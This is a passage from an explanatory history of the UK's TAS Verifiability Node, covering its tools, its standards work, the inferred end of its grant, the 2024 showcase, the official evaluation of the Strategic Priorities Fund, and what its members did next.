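The TAS Verifiability Node listed 63 publications on its website and offered four free tools. HyConf tests whether cyber-physical systems conform to their models, and RoboTool supports RoboWorld and York's other notations. MCAPL is for developing programming languages for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. ROSMonitoring performs runtime checks on robots that use ROS, a widely used set of robot software. Work on at least one of the tools, ROSMonitoring, probably began before the Node did, as its code is in a repository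 that appears to be named after Fisher's former group at Liverpool.

The node also ran a series of at least 56 talks on subjects from neural networks to aerospace. The fiftieth was about the firefighting drone.

The node's members helped to design two standards for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. P7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems, and P7009 covers fail-safe design, which aims to keep a system safe when something goes wrong. Mousavi and colleagues do not specify what the node contributed to either standard. Standards were one of the node's more direct routes into industry, because a manufacturer can follow a standard without learning the mathematics behind it.

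## The end of the grant in 2024 and what followed

The Verifiability Node's funding was due to end on 30 April 2024. This date is inferred from the grant's length, which Aarhus University gives as 42 months, and from the assumption that it began on 1 November 2020, as at least three sister nodes did. Cranfield University gives the same end date for the Security Node.

The actual end may have been later, because the Security Node apparently continued past April. Lancaster University, which led the node, gives its end date as 31 October 2024. The node, which called itself TAS-S, published its final report that month (TAS-S, 2024). The report lists Neeraj Suri as principal investigator until March 2024 and Corinne May-Chahal from April to October, which supports the later date. Cranfield may have recorded the original schedule, or its share of the work may have finished first.

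| Grant | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Node | 1 November 2020 | 30 April 2024 | Cranfield University |
| Security Node | 1 November 2020 | 31 October 2024 | Lancaster University |
| Governance and Regulation Node | 1 November 2020 | 20 April 2024 | Horizon |
| King's share of the Hub | 1 September 2020 | 31 August 2024 | King's College London |
| Verifiability Node | 1 November 2020 (inferred) | 30 April 2024 (inferred) | – |

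The node most likely ended between late April and late October 2024. UKRI was reluctant to extend grants from the Strategic Priorities Fund, as its 2021 call on responsibility had shown. But if the Security Node obtained six more months, the Verifiability Node could have done so too, and it had a better reason than most to ask because it had moved to another university in its first year. An extension would not have raised the £3 million, since it normally gives a project more time to spend the same money.

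The Hub grant at King's, for Luc Moreau's project, ended on 31 August 2024. That date falls within the same range but does not show when Mousavi's project ended.

UKRI had fixed the length of the grant before the work began, so the grant's end in 2024 did not reflect the quality of the research. When a grant like this ends, it stops paying the postdoctoral researchers, who then need new contracts or new jobs. The professors keep their posts but have to compete for another grant if they want to continue the work.

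### The showcase of March 2024

The Hub held a showcase for the whole programme in London on 5 and 6 March 2024, eight weeks before the nodes' scheduled end. The event brochure, *TAS Showcase 2024* (TAS Hub, 2024), lists two days of talks and 26 exhibition stands. Stand 19, "Verified Autonomy", offered "a unifying framework to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems".

The brochure does not name the exhibitors, but they were almost certainly from the Verifiability Node, because a unifying framework was its central aim and no other node had verification as its subject. "Quickly and easily" is a stronger claim than the node's members had made in *Computer*, where they promised foundational research. Exhibition slogans are meant to attract passers-by, so this one is poor evidence that the framework was finished.

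Nobody from the Verifiability Node's management board was a listed speaker. Other nodes were more prominent. Radu Calinescu, who led the Resilience Node, presented a robot-assisted system for assessing patients in hospital emergency departments, and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, who led the Governance and Regulation Node, joined a panel on AI regulation. The speaker most closely connected to the Verifiability Node was Henry Tse, one of its advisers, who had moved to BAE Systems and took part in the closing discussion.

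This probably had more to do with the event's design than with the quality of the node's work. The organisers arranged most of the talks by area of use, such as health, transport, defence and the creative industries, and a mathematical framework that could serve all of these areas doesn't fit under any one of them. Such a framework is also harder to show to visitors than a jazz quartet with three AI performers or a robot that helps autistic children, both of which had stands.

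Ramchurn, the Hub's director, called the showcase "a window into the early results" of the programme. Most of the nodes had nearly spent their money by then, but research often takes years to lead to a product or a regulation.

### How the other nodes signed off

The Functionality Node, which studied systems whose abilities change over time, closed with a short message on its website, *Thanks and goodbye*. One of its main findings was that such changes affect how engineers must specify and verify a system as well as how they design it. It also reported new methods for the formal verification of robot swarms. The Security Node worked on specifying and verifying systems that combine software with physical movement. Because other nodes also worked on verification, it is harder to say what the Verifiability Node alone added.

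The Security Node's final report is much more detailed. It lists 34 people over the life of the project, 62 publications, contributions to an international standard on road safety, and a spin-out company, Mindgard, with 3 million in venture capital (currency not stated). The Verifiability Node, whose grant was about the same size, listed 63 publications on its website.

Both figures look high beside the average for the Strategic Priorities Fund. According to Technopolis, the fund's research grants that began between 2019 and 2022 reported about 11.5 publications for each £1 million. For the Verifiability Node the figure is

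63 ÷ 3 = 21 per £1 million.

The safest conclusion is that the node published about as much as the Security Node, its closest comparison. Its count of nearly twice the average project's is a poor measure of relative productivity, because computer scientists publish many short conference papers, whereas a biologist may spend years on one article. Technopolis also took its numbers from Researchfish, a database where researchers enter their own results and sometimes leave things out, while the node compiled its own list and included papers partly paid for by other funders.

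### What the official evaluation measured

Technopolis consulted more than 280 people between March and July 2025 for the final phase of its evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund. The evaluators wanted to know whether the fund had corrected the weaknesses the Nurse Review had identified, including poor support for interdisciplinary research. They mostly assessed the fund's 34 programmes as wholes, so their findings cannot show whether a single £3 million project was worth the money.

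The TAS programme did well at bringing disciplines together. The evaluators scored the mix of disciplines in each team using the fields in which its members had previously published, with 1 as the world average. They named TAS as one of eleven programmes with projects that scored at least 2.5. Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, one of the later and smaller grants, scored 3.3 and was the only TAS project in their top twenty.

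The Verifiability Node's absence from that list means little, because the evaluators could calculate scores for only 260 of 852 grants. The node may have scored below the top twenty or had no score. A low score would not be surprising, though, since most of its leading members were computer scientists.

The fund's papers also drew more citations than usual, scoring 1.65 on a field-corrected scale where the world average is again 1, against 1.34 for British papers in general. But the same researchers had scored 1.59 before they received the money. Most of the lead therefore came from choosing people whose work other academics already cited heavily, and only a little of it can be due to the fund.

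The clearest practical result that Technopolis reports for TAS is that the Department for Transport used information from the programme when preparing its 2025 Transport AI Action Plan. Technopolis does not attribute this to a particular node. Both the Verifiability Node's research on road junction rules and the Security Node's work on motorways and major roads would have been relevant.

Technopolis concluded that the fund had been good value for money, mainly because its research was cited more often and had more influence on policy than other UKRI research. The financial evidence was thin, since only five programmes had completed a final impact evaluation by April 2025 and only four had put a monetary value on their benefits. The evaluators expected results to appear two or three years after a programme closed, which means 2026 or 2027 for projects that ended in 2024. The evaluators therefore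 collected their evidence too early to see much of what the nodes may eventually achieve.

### The store and the tools

The node estimated that the verified autonomy store would take ten years to become feasible, which meant waiting until about 2030. The brochure for the early 2024 showcase does not mention the store, and what appears to have been the node's stand presented only the framework on which a store would depend.

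A store would also need an owner to keep its checks running and answer for mistakes for as long as engineers relied on it. A fixed-term research grant is badly suited to this because its staff leave when the money runs out. A company, a standards body or a permanent public institute would be a better owner.

The node's four free tools had better prospects of surviving, because the node's website only linked to them. RoboTool was on the pages of York's RoboStar group, MCAPL and ROSMonitoring were in collections belonging to Fisher and Dennis's group, and HyConf was in a separate public code repository. Each could continue as long as a research group had a use for it. That arrangement does not protect the connection between the tools, and the node's main ambition was to connect the results of different methods.

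Technopolis found a similar weakness in the fund's Clean Air programme. Its leaders thought they should have planned from the start for what would follow the programme, and feared that their networks would break up without new money. The Verifiability Node's seven universities faced the same risk, although several of their researchers had worked together for years before the grant and did not need it to stay in touch.

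### What the members did next

Some of the node's work appeared after its scheduled end, including *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) in November 2024. Dennis and Fisher wrote it with seven others, including Kevin Leahy of Worcester Polytechnic Institute in the United States and Hamid Asgari of the technology company Thales. Some of the research took place at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

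Leahy and colleagues acknowledge the node's grant, EP/V026801, along with two other UKRI grants and a Royal Academy of Engineering scheme, so the node supported part of the work. Publication in November does not show that the node was still running then, since articles often come out months after their funding ends. The paper's title indicates that, four years after the node began, two of its leading researchers still saw large unsolved problems in the node's subject.

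Fisher and Dennis's group also worked on Computational Agent Responsibility, another TAS project. According to Autonomy and Verification, it aimed to develop an account of responsibility that philosophers could justify, programmers could build into a machine and engineers could verify. An agent might, for example, decide what to do by considering what it is responsible for. The project extended the node's work on machines that follow explicit rules, but it was not a successor to the node. If it was one of the four grants from the 2021 call, it ran from January 2022 to June 2024, mostly alongside the node.

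Mousavi remained at King's, where he became deputy head of the informatics department, responsible for research. He now lists quantum systems first among the areas where he applies model-based testing. He had begun to move in this direction during the grant, with the 2023 paper he wrote with Gabriel Pontolillo.

The subject is new but the problem is familiar. In property-based testing, which that paper concerns, an engineer states a rule that a program should always obey, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Quantum programs make this awkward because their results are partly random. Suppose a program should produce 0 and 1 equally often. A single run reveals almost nothing. In 1,000 runs a correct program should give about 500 zeros, with a standard deviation, or typical variation, of

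√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16.

A count of 510 would be unremarkable. A count of 560 is almost four standard deviations away, so the program is very probably faulty.

Mousavi still works on autonomous systems. His web page lists trust in them as one of two themes of his work with policymakers and the public, alongside quantum software, and includes a response to a government consultation on self-driving transport.

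### Responsible AI UK

The programme's most visible continuation is Responsible AI UK, a national research programme that UKRI announced in 2023 with £31 million, nearly as much as it had spent on TAS. Ramchurn leads it from Southampton, as he led the Hub, and it draws on lessons from TAS. It has a broader subject, the responsible development and use of AI, including AI that does not control a machine.

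Responsible AI UK is indirectly connected to the Verifiability Node. They had the same funder, and the director of the Hub that coordinated the node went on to direct Responsible AI UK. But Responsible AI UK began under a separate award while the node was still running, and verification is only one of many subjects it could cover. It is better described as a successor to the Hub's role of bringing researchers together than as a successor to the node.
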